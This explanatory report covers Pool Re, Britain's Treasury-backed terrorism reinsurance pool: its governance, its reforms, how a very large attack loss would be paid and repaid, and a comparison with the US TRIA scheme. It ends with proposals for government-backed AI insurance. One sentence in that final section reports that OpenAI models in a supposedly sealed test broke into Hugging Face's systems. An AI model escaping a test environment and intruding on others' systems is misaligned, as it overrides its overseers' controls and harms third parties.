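Legally, Pool Re owns the reserve, and its members own Pool Re. HM Treasury's *Framework Agreement Between Her Majesty's Treasury and Pool Reinsurance Company Limited* (2022), signed after the classification, confirms this.

But the members can do very little with the money. Under the Retrocession Agreement, Pool Re needs the Treasury's written consent to pay them anything beyond their yearly dividend. It also needs consent to sell a material part of its assets, enter a partnership, change its articles of association or wind itself up. It generally needs consent to borrow more than £10 million, except from its own bankers in the ordinary course of business.

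HM Treasury can also demand a floating charge over Pool Re's assets. This is a lender's claim on whatever a company owns at the time, and the company can keep buying and selling assets until it defaults. If Pool Re borrowed £5 billion from the Treasury after an attack and failed to repay it, the charge would generally put the Treasury ahead of ordinary creditors. Pool Re needs the Treasury's consent to give anyone else such a charge.

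The framework agreement adds the kind of controls that apply to a public body. The Treasury approves Pool Re's annual budget and any spending that is "novel or contentious". No more than 20 posts may pay over £150,000 without permission. Pool Re's chief executive can be called before Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, and the Treasury includes Pool Re in its group accounts. Pool Re still chooses its own investments, within guidelines that its board approves.

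The framework agreement is not legally binding, and the Retrocession Agreement prevails if the two conflict. The Treasury worried that Pool Re's directors might have to choose between the framework and their other duties, so it proposed amending the 1993 Act to let ministers give Pool Re binding directions.

Pool Re's chair, Angela Knight, still describes the £7.4 billion as members' funds. The members do own the money, but neither they nor the Treasury can use it for anything except investment, claims, running costs and the yearly payments without the other's agreement. Even if Pool Re closed with money left over, the members would need the Treasury's consent to share it out. The Treasury would have a strong position in that negotiation, since it can end its guarantee of new business at the end of any March with 120 days' notice.

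### What the Treasury considered

The Treasury began a review of Pool Re in September 2020 and published its findings in March 2022. The Treasury's policy is to intervene in a market only while it is failing, so it had to ask whether Pool Re still needed an unlimited guarantee.

One option was to leave conventional attacks, such as bombings, to private insurers and have the Treasury guarantee only losses from non-conventional attacks, which use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or computers. Most respondents to the Treasury's consultation thought private insurers could not provide all the cover businesses needed for conventional attacks, though some thought they could provide an acceptable amount. The Treasury found that Pool Re's reserve would be too small without the guarantee. Buying more reinsurance would not have solved this for long, because reinsurers would probably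 raise their prices or withdraw after an attack, as they had in 1992 and 2001.

The Treasury also considered capping its guarantee at £30 billion or £100 billion. Pool Re could have kept its exemption from the usual capital rules by capping its own liabilities to match. It could have done that by selling less cover, which would have defeated the scheme's purpose, or by promising each policyholder only a share of a limited fund.

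If an attack led to £60 billion of claims and the fund held £30 billion, a shop owner who needed £200,000 to rebuild would get £100,000. The owner might also wait a long time for the money, because nobody could be sure of that figure until insurers had added up the claims on thousands of damaged buildings. Some respondents told HM Treasury that they still favoured a cap, and pointed to other countries that have one.

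Excluding nuclear attacks would have removed the most expensive risk from the guarantee. But almost no private insurer covers nuclear terrorism, and many investors insist on comprehensive terrorism insurance. The Treasury would also have given up payment for a risk it might well have had to bear anyway.

The Treasury extended the unlimited guarantee for five years, on condition that Pool Re moved more risk to private insurers and did not run down its reserve without permission. Much of the evidence for this decision came from Pool Re and its members, who benefit from the guarantee, although the Government Actuary's Department also carried out an independent review.

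The Treasury also kept the "cede all business" and "all or nothing" rules after finding little sign that they were holding back private competitors. It reported that no respondent asked for their removal, but one called them unnecessary and too restrictive.

### A price cut of 20% or 14%

The review also led to lower prices. HM Treasury's *Pool Re to offer cheaper premiums and unlimited guarantee extended* announced a 20% cut in the scheme's overall pricing. But Pool Re says the cut it made that October averaged 14% nationwide, with reductions of up to 30% outside towns and cities.

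Both figures could be right, because the cut varied by zone. Insurance Journal put it at about 20% outside central London. If central London supplied 30% of premiums, which is only a guess, and its prices did not change, a 20% cut everywhere else would lower the average by 14%. Alternatively, the final cut may have been smaller than the Treasury had announced. The 14% figure is safer, because Pool Re reported it after the cut had taken effect.

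### One contract for each insurer

The largest change came on 1 April 2025, when Pool Re stopped reinsuring policies one at a time and began offering each member a single yearly contract, called a treaty, for all its terrorism business. Members had voted for the change by a large majority in March 2024, and the Treasury approved it three days later.

| | Until March 2025 | From April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
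| What a member reinsures | Each policy | Its whole portfolio |
| How Pool Re sets the price | Fixed tariff: four zones for property, one national rate for business interruption | A model of the member's portfolio, with changes smoothed from year to year |
| Which policies a year's cover applies to | Those that began or renewed that year | Any policy that suffers a loss from an attack beginning that year |
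| Member's retention | One limit per attack and one per year, whatever the weapon | One yearly limit for non-conventional attacks and one for all others |
| Who chooses the retention | Pool Re, according to the member's market share | The member, above a minimum that Pool Re sets |

Unlike the old tariff, the model takes account of how close together a member's buildings are. Suppose one insurer covered £5 billion of offices spread across central London, and another covered £5 billion of offices in a few streets around Bishopsgate. If all the offices were in the same zone, both insurers would have paid Pool Re the same under the old tariff, although a single bomb could destroy much of the Bishopsgate portfolio.

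The model's data on where buildings are is much more exact than its estimates of how often terrorists will attack them. Pool Re reviewed its attack scenarios with officials, academics and private experts and revised how often it expected them to happen. An independent reviewer also examined the model's assumptions. But every claim up to the 2022 review came from a conventional attack, so nobody can use past claims to check an estimate for a radioactive device in London. The model probably divides the cost more fairly among members, but it is less reliable for deciding how much they should pay in total.

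The third row of the table explains why Pool Re refunded more than £115 million in 2025. An insurer that sold a twelve-month policy in October 2024 had paid Pool Re for cover until October 2025. From April 2025 the new contract covered the policy instead, so Pool Re returned the premium for the remaining six months.

The treaty also lets Pool Re set each year's premiums and retentions without the Treasury's permission, which it previously needed to change its tariff.

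### Two retentions

The Treasury wanted members to bear more of the first losses from an attack. Many were willing to do so for bombs, but not for a chemical or nuclear attack, where the damage is much harder to predict. Under the old scheme, the same retention applied to both, so members could not accept more of one risk without more of the other. The Treasury feared that some would sell less terrorism cover or stop selling it.

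Members can now choose a different retention for each of the two risks. For example, an insurer might choose £5 million for non-conventional attacks and £12 million for all others. If a bomb in June costs it £9 million, it pays the whole amount. If an arson attack in November costs it £6 million, it pays £3 million and Pool Re pays the rest, because the insurer's total for the year has reached £12 million. If a chemical attack in January then costs it £20 million, Pool Re pays all of it, because a member never has to pay more in one year than the higher of its two retentions.

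Pool Re based each member's minimum retention for the first year on what that member previously had to bear from a single attack. A member that agrees to a higher retention pays a lower premium, and Pool Re expected to use its prices to make the minimum less attractive over time.

In an early case, on 23 March 2026, attackers set fire to three ambulances at the Machzike Hadath synagogue in north London and damaged the building. The Treasury certified the attack as terrorism. A member insurer reported a claim to Pool Re, apparently from this attack, that was too small for Pool Re to pay any of it. The claim still counted towards the insurer's retention for the year, so if a larger attack had hit the same insurer before the end of March, Pool Re would have started paying at a slightly lower loss.

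### How much risk has moved

| | Before April 2025 | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' combined retentions | £275m | £452m | £536m |
| Private retrocession | £2.4bn | £2.75bn | £2.75bn |
| Catastrophe bonds | £100m | £100m | £200m |
| Total | £2.78bn | £3.30bn | £3.49bn |

The total rose by about a quarter. Roughly half of the increase came from retrocession, and little of that can be due to the treaty, because Pool Re agreed the larger programme shortly before the treaty began. Still, reinsurers and investors seem more willing to take on terrorism risk. Pool Re sold its latest catastrophe bond during the war in Iran, at a lower interest rate than before.

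Members' retentions have probably risen by less than the apparent near-doubling. In 2022 the Treasury put the risk that members retained at £420 million, above the £275 million that Pool Re gives for the period just before the treaty. The likeliest explanation is that £275 million was the limit for one attack and £420 million was the limit for a whole year. The new retentions are all yearly limits, so if this explanation is right, the most that members could lose in a single attack has risen by 95%, but the most they could lose in a year has risen by only 28%. Even the 28% may be too high, since Pool Re also raised the yearly limit between 2022 and 2024.

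Members would pay the full £536 million only if every one of them used up its retention. If a bomb damaged a few streets and the insurers of those buildings had combined retentions of £150 million, members would pay at most £150 million, however large the loss.

Even so, the private money in the table is more than twice what Bishopsgate cost insurers in today's prices. Heseltine expected the pool to close once private insurers had recovered, and they arguably have recovered enough to cover an attack of that size. But they might not keep providing that cover after such an attack. Members choose their retentions every year, so after a costly bombing they could all return to the minimum, and Pool Re would have to renew its retrocession with reinsurers that had just lost money. The catastrophe bonds last three years, which would give Pool Re more time. Some respondents warned the Treasury that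 higher retentions could make terrorism cover scarcer and more expensive just when the danger was greatest.

### The firms with no cover

None of this protects a business that has no terrorism insurance. Pool Re's chief executive, Tom Clementi, said in a press release that only 4% of small and medium-sized firms had cover and that many more probably thought they did (Pool Re, 2025).

Business owners can easily assume that they are insured against terrorism, because ordinary commercial policies cover fire and explosion. If arsonists burn down a café over an unpaid debt, its insurer will normally pay, but if they do it for a political cause and the Treasury certifies the attack as terrorism, an owner without separate terrorism cover may get nothing.

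The 4% comes from a survey by the Federation of Small Businesses, according to CIR Magazine's *Pool Re launches incentive scheme to boost SME terrorism cover*. In 2020, respondents to the Treasury's consultation had often put the figure at 10% to 20%. Take-up did not necessarily fall, because the earlier figure was an industry estimate and the survey asked about dedicated terrorism insurance, which owners with a broader policy might not have mentioned. But there is no sign that the 2022 price cut persuaded many small firms to buy cover.

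The gap must be much smaller by value, because Pool Re reinsures £1.9 trillion of commercial property and some small firms own little that a bomb could damage. But losing one shop and several months of trade can put a small firm out of business, while a large company could probably absorb the same loss.

The Treasury refused to make terrorism insurance compulsory or to require brokers to offer it. British businesses do not have to insure their own property against anything, and the Treasury did not want terrorism to be the first exception. Take-up is far higher in the United States, where insurers must offer the cover. Low prices may explain part of the difference, but the requirement to offer cover probably helps too.

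### The incentive scheme

Pool Re has responded since April 2026 by rewarding insurers that include terrorism cover automatically, as they did before 1993. A member gets a discount on its reinsurance if it adds the cover to some or all of its small-business policies at little or no extra cost to the customer. Customers cannot opt out (Rodriguez, 2026, *Pool Re launches scheme to expand terrorism cover for SMEs*). Insurance Business' *Aviva embeds terrorism cover in SME policies* reports discounts of up to 90% outside central London.

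To see why an insurer might accept, suppose it covers 100 small shops outside London, five of them against terrorism, and pays Pool Re £50 a year for each of the five, or £250 in all. If it covers all 100 against terrorism and gets a 90% discount, it pays £5 for each, or £500 in all. For another £250 a year, it can cover twenty times as many shops against terrorism. It would lose whatever it had charged the five owners for terrorism cover and have more claims to pay within its own retention, but it would no longer have to persuade each customer to buy the cover.

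In this example, Pool Re collects twice as much for roughly twenty times the risk. Either the old price was far too high for such shops, or the new price is too low and other premiums will have to make up the difference. The old price may well have been too high, since terrorists rarely attack small towns. Compulsory cover also prevents adverse selection.

The incentive scheme, however, conflicts with the Treasury's other aim of returning risk to private insurers. Higher retentions move risk from Pool Re to those insurers, but the scheme brings hundreds of thousands of new businesses into a pool that the Treasury guarantees. The expansion can still be defended, because the owners of those businesses currently carry the risk themselves and would probably ask the government for help after a large attack.

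Pool Re has also made it easier for small firms to insure against lost trade when their own premises are undamaged, as happened to businesses around Borough Market in 2017. It cut its price for this cover by 60%, and small firms can now buy it for terrorism even if they do not have it for other risks. The cover applies only if the terrorism happens within a mile of the premises or leads the authorities to restrict access to them.

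Jonathan Gray, Pool Re's chief underwriting officer, predicted that once one insurer added terrorism cover to its policies for small and medium-sized businesses, others would follow. Aviva was the first, adding it to some of the policies it sells online from 24 August 2026 (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026, *Aviva adds terrorism cover as standard in digital SME policies*). Two days later, Axa confirmed that it planned to do the same from November, at no extra cost to customers (Luckham, 2026, *Axa to add SME terrorism cover at no extra cost from November*). Pool Re expects insurers to need six to nine months to change their systems, so even those that decided to join in April 2026 might not start selling the new policies until early 2027.

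## How a very large loss would be paid today

A business can claim on its terrorism cover only after the Treasury has agreed that the attack was terrorism. The Treasury took this step after the March 2026 arson attack on the Machzike Hadath synagogue, but the damage was too small for Pool Re to pay anything. No attack has yet exhausted Pool Re's reserve and forced it to turn to the Treasury, so only the contracts show how that would work.

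### Certification

An insurer that suspects terrorism tells Pool Re, and Pool Re notifies the Treasury. Under the contracts HM Treasury has published, it then has 21 days to certify the attack as terrorism or refuse. If Pool Re gave notice on the day of the synagogue attack, 23 March, the deadline was 13 April.

The 1993 Act counts an attack as terrorism only if it is linked to an organisation that uses force to influence governments. That definition suits a group like the IRA better than someone who plans an attack alone after reading propaganda online. In 2025–26 the Treasury published new guidance on how it interprets the definition. According to Pool Re, one person can commit an act of terrorism but must have a link to such an organisation. A hoax may also qualify, even though it damages no property. Arson by someone with political motives but no link to any organisation would presumably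 not qualify, and the property's owner would have to claim on ordinary fire insurance.

The Treasury has a financial interest in refusing to certify an attack, because Pool Re then pays nothing, which protects the Treasury's guarantee and its share of Pool Re's profit. Pool Re can therefore take a refusal to a tribunal of three. Pool Re and the Treasury each choose a barrister with high security clearance from the panel of senior counsel who represent the government in court. The president of the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators appoints a retired senior judge to chair. If both sides took all the time they are allowed, a hearing could begin about six weeks after Pool Re first notified the Treasury.

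Either side can show the tribunal secret evidence in the other's absence, and the other side receives only a summary. The Treasury is more likely to have such evidence, so Pool Re could lose without fully learning why. The tribunal's decision is final. The owner of the damaged building has no part in the case, even though the result may determine which policy, if any, pays.

After certification, Pool Re has 28 days to tell its members whether the attack was conventional or non-conventional, because a member may have a different retention for each. A member that disagrees can ask for a ruling from a senior insurance barrister. For an insurer with retentions of £5 million and £12 million, the classification could change the amount it pays by £7 million.

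### From the insurer to Pool Re

An insurer handles a terrorism claim much like an ordinary fire claim, but with more reporting. It must send Pool Re details of the damage and appoint a professional loss adjuster if it expects the claim to exceed £100,000. Pool Re does not cover losses under motor policies, so if the three ambulances burnt outside the synagogue had ordinary vehicle insurance, only the damage to the building could count towards the insurer's retention.

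The date of the attack determines which year's retention applies. The synagogue attack happened eight days before the 2025–26 insurance year ended, so its losses fall under that year's retention even if the repairs took until the autumn.

Suppose the damage had been £9 million and the insurer had a retention of £7.5 million, with no earlier losses that year. The insurer would have paid the full £9 million and then claimed £1.5 million from Pool Re, which must pay within 30 days of receiving the evidence.

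An insurer with thousands of claims from one attack could find it difficult to pay first. Pool Re can choose to send its share before the insurer pays, after considering the insurer's finances. If an insurer is more than 60 days late in paying a customer, Pool Re can pay the customer directly, but it needs the Treasury's written consent to recover the money from the Treasury. An insurer cannot claim damages from Pool Re for a delay that the Treasury caused.

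### A £20 billion attack

Suppose a conventional attack on 31 March 2026 caused £20 billion of insured damage, about fourteen times the cost of the Bishopsgate bombing in today's money. The table lists the sources of payment from first to last, in the order Pool Re gives for that date.

| Source of money | Part of the loss it covers | Amount (£bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Members' retentions | First £0.45bn | 0.45 |
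| First part of the reserve | £0.45bn to £0.90bn | 0.45 |
| Catastrophe bond | £0.90bn to £1.00bn | 0.10 |
| Private retrocession | £1.00bn to £3.75bn | 2.75 |
| Rest of the reserve | £3.75bn to £10.74bn | 6.99 |
| Treasury: return of past fees | £10.74bn to £13.11bn | 2.37 |
| Treasury: repayable funding | Above £13.11bn | 6.89 |
| **Total** | | **20.00** |

Private reinsurers pay before Pool Re uses most of its reserve. This order makes little difference in a £20 billion attack, which would use up both the reinsurance and the reserve, but it matters a lot in a smaller one. A £3 billion attack would take only £0.45 billion from the reserve, while bond investors and private reinsurers would pay £2.1 billion.

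Pool Re's chief executive, Tom Clementi, writes that close to £13 billion of capital would be used before taxpayers had to pay for an attack. That total includes £2.37 billion of past fees that Pool Re paid to the Treasury. The Treasury would have to find that money again, so taxpayers would start paying once losses passed £10.74 billion. In this example, the Treasury pays £9.26 billion of the £20 billion loss, or 46%.

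The Treasury could have to pay more than this. If Pool Re's investments lost a tenth of their value while it was selling them, the Treasury would pay another £0.74 billion. If a private reinsurer defaulted, the Treasury would cover its share and keep whatever the reinsurer paid later. The Treasury would also pay more if some members had no customers near the attack, because members would then pay less than £0.45 billion.

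The contract measures Pool Re's own share by its adjusted retained earnings instead of the market value of its fund, but the difference is probably small. Retained earnings were £6.88 billion, and the contract adds back fees that Pool Re owes the Treasury. If those fees make up most of the £0.51 billion of reinsurance liabilities in its accounts, the adjusted figure is close to the fund's £7.45 billion.

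Since April 2026, members have kept more of the risk and Pool Re has had a second catastrophe bond. Together, these changes would reduce the Treasury's payment by about £0.18 billion.

The Treasury would probably not have to pay for some time. The 1993 Bishopsgate bombing cost Pool Re about £360 million, but by the end of 1995 Pool Re had paid only £227 million for all attacks. If insurers settled a £20 billion loss at that speed, Pool Re's own money and the private cover would last into the third year. Insurers might settle claims faster now, but few owners could rebuild a district of offices in less than three years.

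Pool Re's *Our Unique Membership Scheme*, a web page for insurers, promises members "immediate liquidity" even after a series of catastrophes. The contract partly supports this. Pool Re reports to the Treasury every quarter and can ask for an advance if it expects to run out of money in the next quarter. The Treasury must first agree with Pool Re's estimate of the loss, and it cannot unreasonably withhold or delay that agreement. But the contract doesn't specify how many days the Treasury has to pay.

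### What Pool Re would owe

Schedule 2 of the Retrocession Agreement treats repayment as part of the fee Pool Re pays the Treasury. Each year, Pool Re owes either the ordinary fee or everything the Treasury has paid towards claims minus all the fees it has received since 1993, whichever is larger. In this example, Pool Re would owe £9.26 billion minus £2.37 billion, or £6.89 billion.

The ordinary fee is therefore included in the £6.89 billion. Later payments also count towards the debt, so until Pool Re had repaid it, the Treasury would in effect be guaranteeing new business for free.

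Interest on the debt is charged at SONIA plus two percentage points, the same rate as on unpaid fees, and compounds every three months. If SONIA is 4%, roughly where it was in the autumn of 2025, the rate is 6% and the interest on £6.89 billion is about £420 million a year. Pool Re's premium income in 2025–26 was £267 million, or 3.9% of the debt. Even with SONIA at 2%, the interest would be about £280 million a year.

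Pool Re would not have to pay any of this at first. The Treasury can demand payment only from a Surplus, and the attack would leave Pool Re's adjusted retained earnings close to zero, below the £1 billion threshold. At 2025–26 levels, Pool Re would have about £193 million a year left from premiums after paying for private reinsurance and running costs, so it would take about five years to reach £1 billion.

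That is too slow to stop the claim for 2025–26 from lapsing at the end of 2028. The Treasury could still recover its money after that, because the same payments may count again when it calculates what Pool Re owes for a later year. But interest for a later year starts only on the first day of that year.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the Treasury paid its whole share in April 2026 and a Surplus appeared early in 2031. By then Pool Re's liabilities for 2025–26, 2026–27 and 2027–28 would have lapsed. The Treasury could still claim the £6.89 billion as part of the calculation for 2028–29, but with interest only from April 2028, so it would lose two years' interest, or about £870 million.

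The contract's wording leaves a larger doubt. In calculating the Surplus, Pool Re must ignore any amount it is "entitled to receive" from the Treasury. If that means only money the Treasury has yet to pay, Pool Re restarts near zero, as assumed here. If it also means money the Treasury has already paid, Pool Re restarts about £9 billion below zero and would have to earn more than £10 billion before the Treasury could demand anything. The first reading fits the purpose of a repayable facility much better, but arbitrators might have to decide.

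The contract has no fixed timetable for repayment. It requires Pool Re and the Treasury to discuss one when an attack looks likely to exhaust Pool Re's own share. They would therefore negotiate the terms in the weeks after the attack, when insurers, and probably ministers, would want terrorism cover to stay affordable.

### Whether taxpayers would get their money back

Pool Re describes the guarantee as an uncapped credit facility that it would repay from future premiums, and concludes that "in the long term, the arrangement runs at nil cost to the taxpayer".

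For the first £2.37 billion, this is fair, since the Treasury would only be giving back fees it had already received.

Pool Re would struggle to repay the £6.89 billion. Once it had rebuilt £1 billion of earnings, it might be able to pay the Treasury about £233 million a year, with £193 million from premiums and perhaps £40 million from investments. That is little more than half of the yearly interest. Each year's unpaid interest lapses, so the debt would not grow forever, but the Treasury would lose that interest. Even if all the payments went towards the original £6.89 billion, repayment would take about thirty years, after a five-year wait.

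If the government borrows at 5%, those thirty years of payments would be worth about £2.8 billion in 2026. Taxpayers would have lost around £4 billion.

The result depends heavily on the size of the attack. The next table uses the same 6% interest rate.

| Insured loss | Treasury pays | Pool Re must repay | Interest in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| £15bn | £4.26bn | £1.89bn | £0.12bn |
| £20bn | £9.26bn | £6.89bn | £0.42bn |
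| £30bn | £19.26bn | £16.89bn | £1.04bn |
| £50bn | £39.26bn | £36.89bn | £2.26bn |

Pool Re has £193 million a year to spare, enough to cover the interest after a loss of up to about £16 billion. So at today's prices the claim of nil cost is plausible for a loss somewhat larger than Pool Re's resources, but wrong for one much larger.

But prices would rise. Pool Re's premiums rose by 75% in the year after the Bishopsgate bombing, and its rates doubled when it widened its cover in 2002. To repay £6.89 billion with full interest over thirty years, it would need about £580 million a year in premiums, or 2.2 times its current income. To repay it in ten years, it would need about £1 billion a year, or 3.8 times its current income.

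Businesses might be able to bear a doubling of the price. Pool Re reinsures £2.3 trillion of property and business interruption and collects an average of about £1,160 a year for every £10 million of cover. At 2.2 times that, the price would be about £2,500, less than the 1993 price for an office block outside the city centres, which was perhaps £3,200 in today's money. British businesses have paid such prices before, although many declined the cover.

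However, they would have to keep paying them for a generation. Private reinsurers, with no old debt to repay, would return in the meantime, as they did in the late 1990s. Pool Re's premiums fell by 84% from 1997 to 1999, and another such fall would leave it with far too little income to repay the Treasury. Members must reinsure all their terrorism business with Pool Re, which offers some protection, but they can leave at the end of any March with seven days' notice.

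After one large attack, Pool Re would send the Treasury everything above its first £1 billion of retained earnings, so its reserve would stay small for decades. If a second large attack happened in that time, the Treasury would have to start paying at a much lower level of loss than it did for the first.

Even large price rises would not allow Pool Re to repay the Treasury after a £50 billion attack. The interest alone would be more than eight times Pool Re's current premiums, and the Treasury should expect to write off most of the debt.

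### Ending the agreement

Either Pool Re or the Treasury can end the Retrocession Agreement at the end of any March by giving 120 days' notice. Notice for March 2027 had to arrive by 1 December 2026. If neither side gave it by then, the ordinary procedure cannot end the agreement before 31 March 2028.

Ending the agreement does not free the Treasury from liability for an attack that has already happened. The Treasury stays liable for policies that began or renewed before the agreement ended, for binding quotations insurers had already issued, and for the run-off cover that protects members until their existing policies expire. A twelve-month policy that began a week before the agreement ended would keep its backing for nearly a year afterwards.

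The Treasury can also end the agreement immediately in some circumstances, such as when Pool Re commits a serious breach or cannot pay its debts. All the fees and interest then fall due at once, whether or not there is a Surplus. In practice this would not produce much money, because no matter how the agreement ends, the Treasury can collect unpaid sums only from what Pool Re has left after its running costs, its reserves for claims and the cost of its private reinsurance.

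Closing the scheme would probably also end the debt. The £6.89 billion remains after one year's liability lapses only because it can count again in a later year, and there would be no later years once the agreement ended. If the scheme closed in March 2029, the last liability would lapse on 31 December 2031 unless a Surplus had appeared.

Members might therefore prefer to abandon an indebted Pool Re and start a new pool. But the new pool would also need a guarantee, which only the Treasury could provide, so the Treasury could insist that the new pool take on the old debt. This bargaining power probably protects taxpayers better than anything in Schedule 2.

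### The same loss under TRIA

At an assumed exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, £20 billion is $26 billion. Suppose an attack in 2026 caused that much insured damage in an American city, the US Treasury secretary certified the attack, and TRIA covered all the losses.

The result also depends on which insurers had to pay. If the losses were spread across the whole industry in proportion to premiums, the government would pay nothing, because insurers' deductibles total roughly $59 billion. But a real attack would be concentrated in one place. In the US Treasury's Ashburn exercise, about $8.6 billion of the $14.6 billion loss fell within deductibles. We therefore assume that the insurers in this example had combined deductibles of $10 billion and that each lost more than its own deductible.

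The insurers would pay the first $10 billion. The government would pay 80% of the remaining $16 billion, or $12.8 billion, and the insurers would pay the other $3.2 billion. The government would then have to recover 140% of what it had paid, or $17.9 billion, through a surcharge on commercial insurance.

| | Pool Re, £20bn loss | TRIA, $26bn loss |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers of the damaged property | £0.45bn, as claims arise | $13.2bn, as claims arise |
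| Money saved before the attack | £7.44bn from the reserve | None in the programme |
| Private reinsurers and bond investors | £2.85bn, early on | Part of the insurers' $13.2bn, if they have bought cover |
| Government at first | £9.26bn, once Pool Re's own money has gone | $12.8bn, as insurers' claims pass their deductibles |
| Sum to be recovered | £6.89bn plus interest | $17.9bn |
| Who repays | Future buyers of terrorism cover | Future buyers of commercial insurance, with or without terrorism cover |
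| When they repay | Only when Pool Re has a Surplus | Through a surcharge after the attack |
| Who loses if they do not | British taxpayers | American taxpayers |

The two governments initially pay nearly the same share, 46% in Britain and 49% in the United States. The shares are close partly because of the assumptions used. With combined deductibles of $20 billion, the American government would pay only $4.8 billion.

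American insurers would have to pay half of the loss from their own capital and reinsurance, and some might fail. British insurers would pay about 2%, because their customers' earlier premiums had built the reserve.

The American government is much more likely to get its money back. Judging by the deductibles, insurers collect about $290 billion a year in premiums on the kinds of policy that carry the surcharge. The $17.9 billion is about 6% of one year's premiums, while Pool Re's debt is about 26 years of its premiums. The extra 40% takes the place of interest, and would equal about 3.4% a year if the money were repaid in one sum after ten years.

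Congress could still cancel the surcharge, especially if businesses in distant states objected to paying for an attack on New York. British taxpayers would lose money even without a change in the law if Pool Re kept its prices low or insurers left the scheme.

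## 2024 to 2026: proposals for government-backed AI insurance

Britain and the United States created their backstops after large terrorist attacks drove insurers out of the market. Many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI before it has caused any loss on that scale. More than 60 American insurers have applied to exclude AI losses from business policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. State regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests by April 2026.

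### The market in late 2026

The applicants include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and AIG has said it has no current plans to do so. Some of the exclusions are very broad. W.R. Berkley's applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because the person suing it mentions AI in the complaint.

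A study of insurers' filings by the research organisation RAND found that most insurers neither explicitly cover AI losses nor exclude them (Hinton 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). If an accountant's AI tool produces bad tax advice, an ordinary professional liability policy may pay because it does not exclude the claim. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues think most of the risk insurers carry from AI agents (systems that act with little human oversight) comes from silent cover, and that insurers have not priced it. British insurers covered terrorism in much the same way until 1992.

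A few specialists sell explicit AI cover. Munich Re pays if an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard, for example by making too many errors. Armilla covers losses from inaccurate output, up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout now works, offers up to $50 million of cover to companies whose AI agents meet its safety standard. Outside testers check compliance every quarter. The insurer CFC added AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026.

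These limits are far too low for the companies that build the largest models. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and that its insurance did not cover the full cost. Anthropic also warns in its share prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance available.

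Developers pass much of the remaining risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous twelve months, although copyright claims have separate terms. A company that pays $100,000 a year and loses $5 million through a model's error could generally recover no more than $100,000.

Some victims have no contract at all. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be in a sealed test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to strengthen the community's defences, and CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed.

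More cover would be expensive. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects, based on conversations with insurers, that a few might sell a developer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year. At 10%, $300 million of cover would cost $30 million a year. Pool Re pays its private reinsurers less than 2% of the limit. Trout thinks nobody would sell cover much beyond $500 million.

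### Trout's nuclear precedent

Trout had proposed a role for the state in two short papers in 2024, before joining AIUC. The first, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024), starts from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the American law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident. The nuclear operators together cover about the next $13 billion, which they pay only after an accident, and the government backs them.

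Trout would make AI developers liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims could claim without proving negligence, but only against the developer, not against the businesses using its model. The law would cap the developer's total liability, and developers would have to buy insurance for it.

Part of the case for compulsory insurance is that the companies likely to lead the industry may well be those that underestimate the danger. If several developers estimate the danger of a new model, the one with the lowest estimate will be the most willing to build it. An insurer would charge that developer now for a loss the developer expects never to happen.

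Trout points out that even without a liability cap, bankruptcy limits what developers can pay. If a developer has $50 billion and causes $150 billion of damage, the victims lose $100 billion even if the developer is legally liable for all of it. A cap well above the developer's wealth, with insurance up to the cap, would leave victims better off. Trout doubts that raising a cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers more careful.

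AI developers would struggle to find even $50 billion of insurance. OpenAI's cover is reportedly $300 million, less than 1% of that amount. A law requiring $50 billion or more of cover would stop development unless the state supplied nearly all of it.

### A fee for each training run

The second paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), deals with disasters too large for private insurers. Under its proposal, the government would insure developers directly and charge them a fee each time they trained a model above a certain size, measured by the computing power used and adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are.

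The fee would depend on the risk. Suppose a training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million, and a developer that halved the risk would save $50 million. Nuclear operators paid the government a fee based on each plant's maximum power, so the fee gave them no reason to run a plant more safely once they had built it.

A government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be. It would survey experts to estimate the probabilities, including the developers, who know the most about their models but want a low fee. Trout proposes to get honest answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

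Each expert gives an answer, predicts what the others will answer, and earns more if their own answer is more common than the group predicted. Suppose the agency asks 100 experts whether a model has more than a 1% chance of causing a certain disaster. On average, they predict that 25 will say yes, but 40 do. Those 40 earn more than the 60 who said no, even though the 60 are the majority.

The payments reward honesty because people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. An expert who privately believes the risk is high expects the group to underestimate the number of yes answers, and so expects to earn the most by saying yes. The agency can pay everyone immediately, without waiting decades to see whether the disaster happens.

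The method works only if each expert expects most of the others to be honest, so Trout wants independent experts to far outnumber developers. The agency could also ignore a developer's answers when it sets that developer's own fee. Developers might then agree to give low estimates for one another, so Trout proposes fining them for collusion and rewarding whistleblowers.

These precautions protect against lying, but not against a mistake that most experts share. If nearly all of them honestly underestimate a danger, the survey will reward them and the fee will be too low. Trout acknowledges that Prelec's method has had few tests, and none of those Trout cites involved billions of dollars.

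Trout would use the fees to help pay for safety research rather than save them for future claims. Projects with several backers would get more public money under his formula. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would add $12 million, but if one developer gave the full $4 million, it would add nothing. The formula favors research that is useful to the whole industry, which no single company has enough reason to fund.

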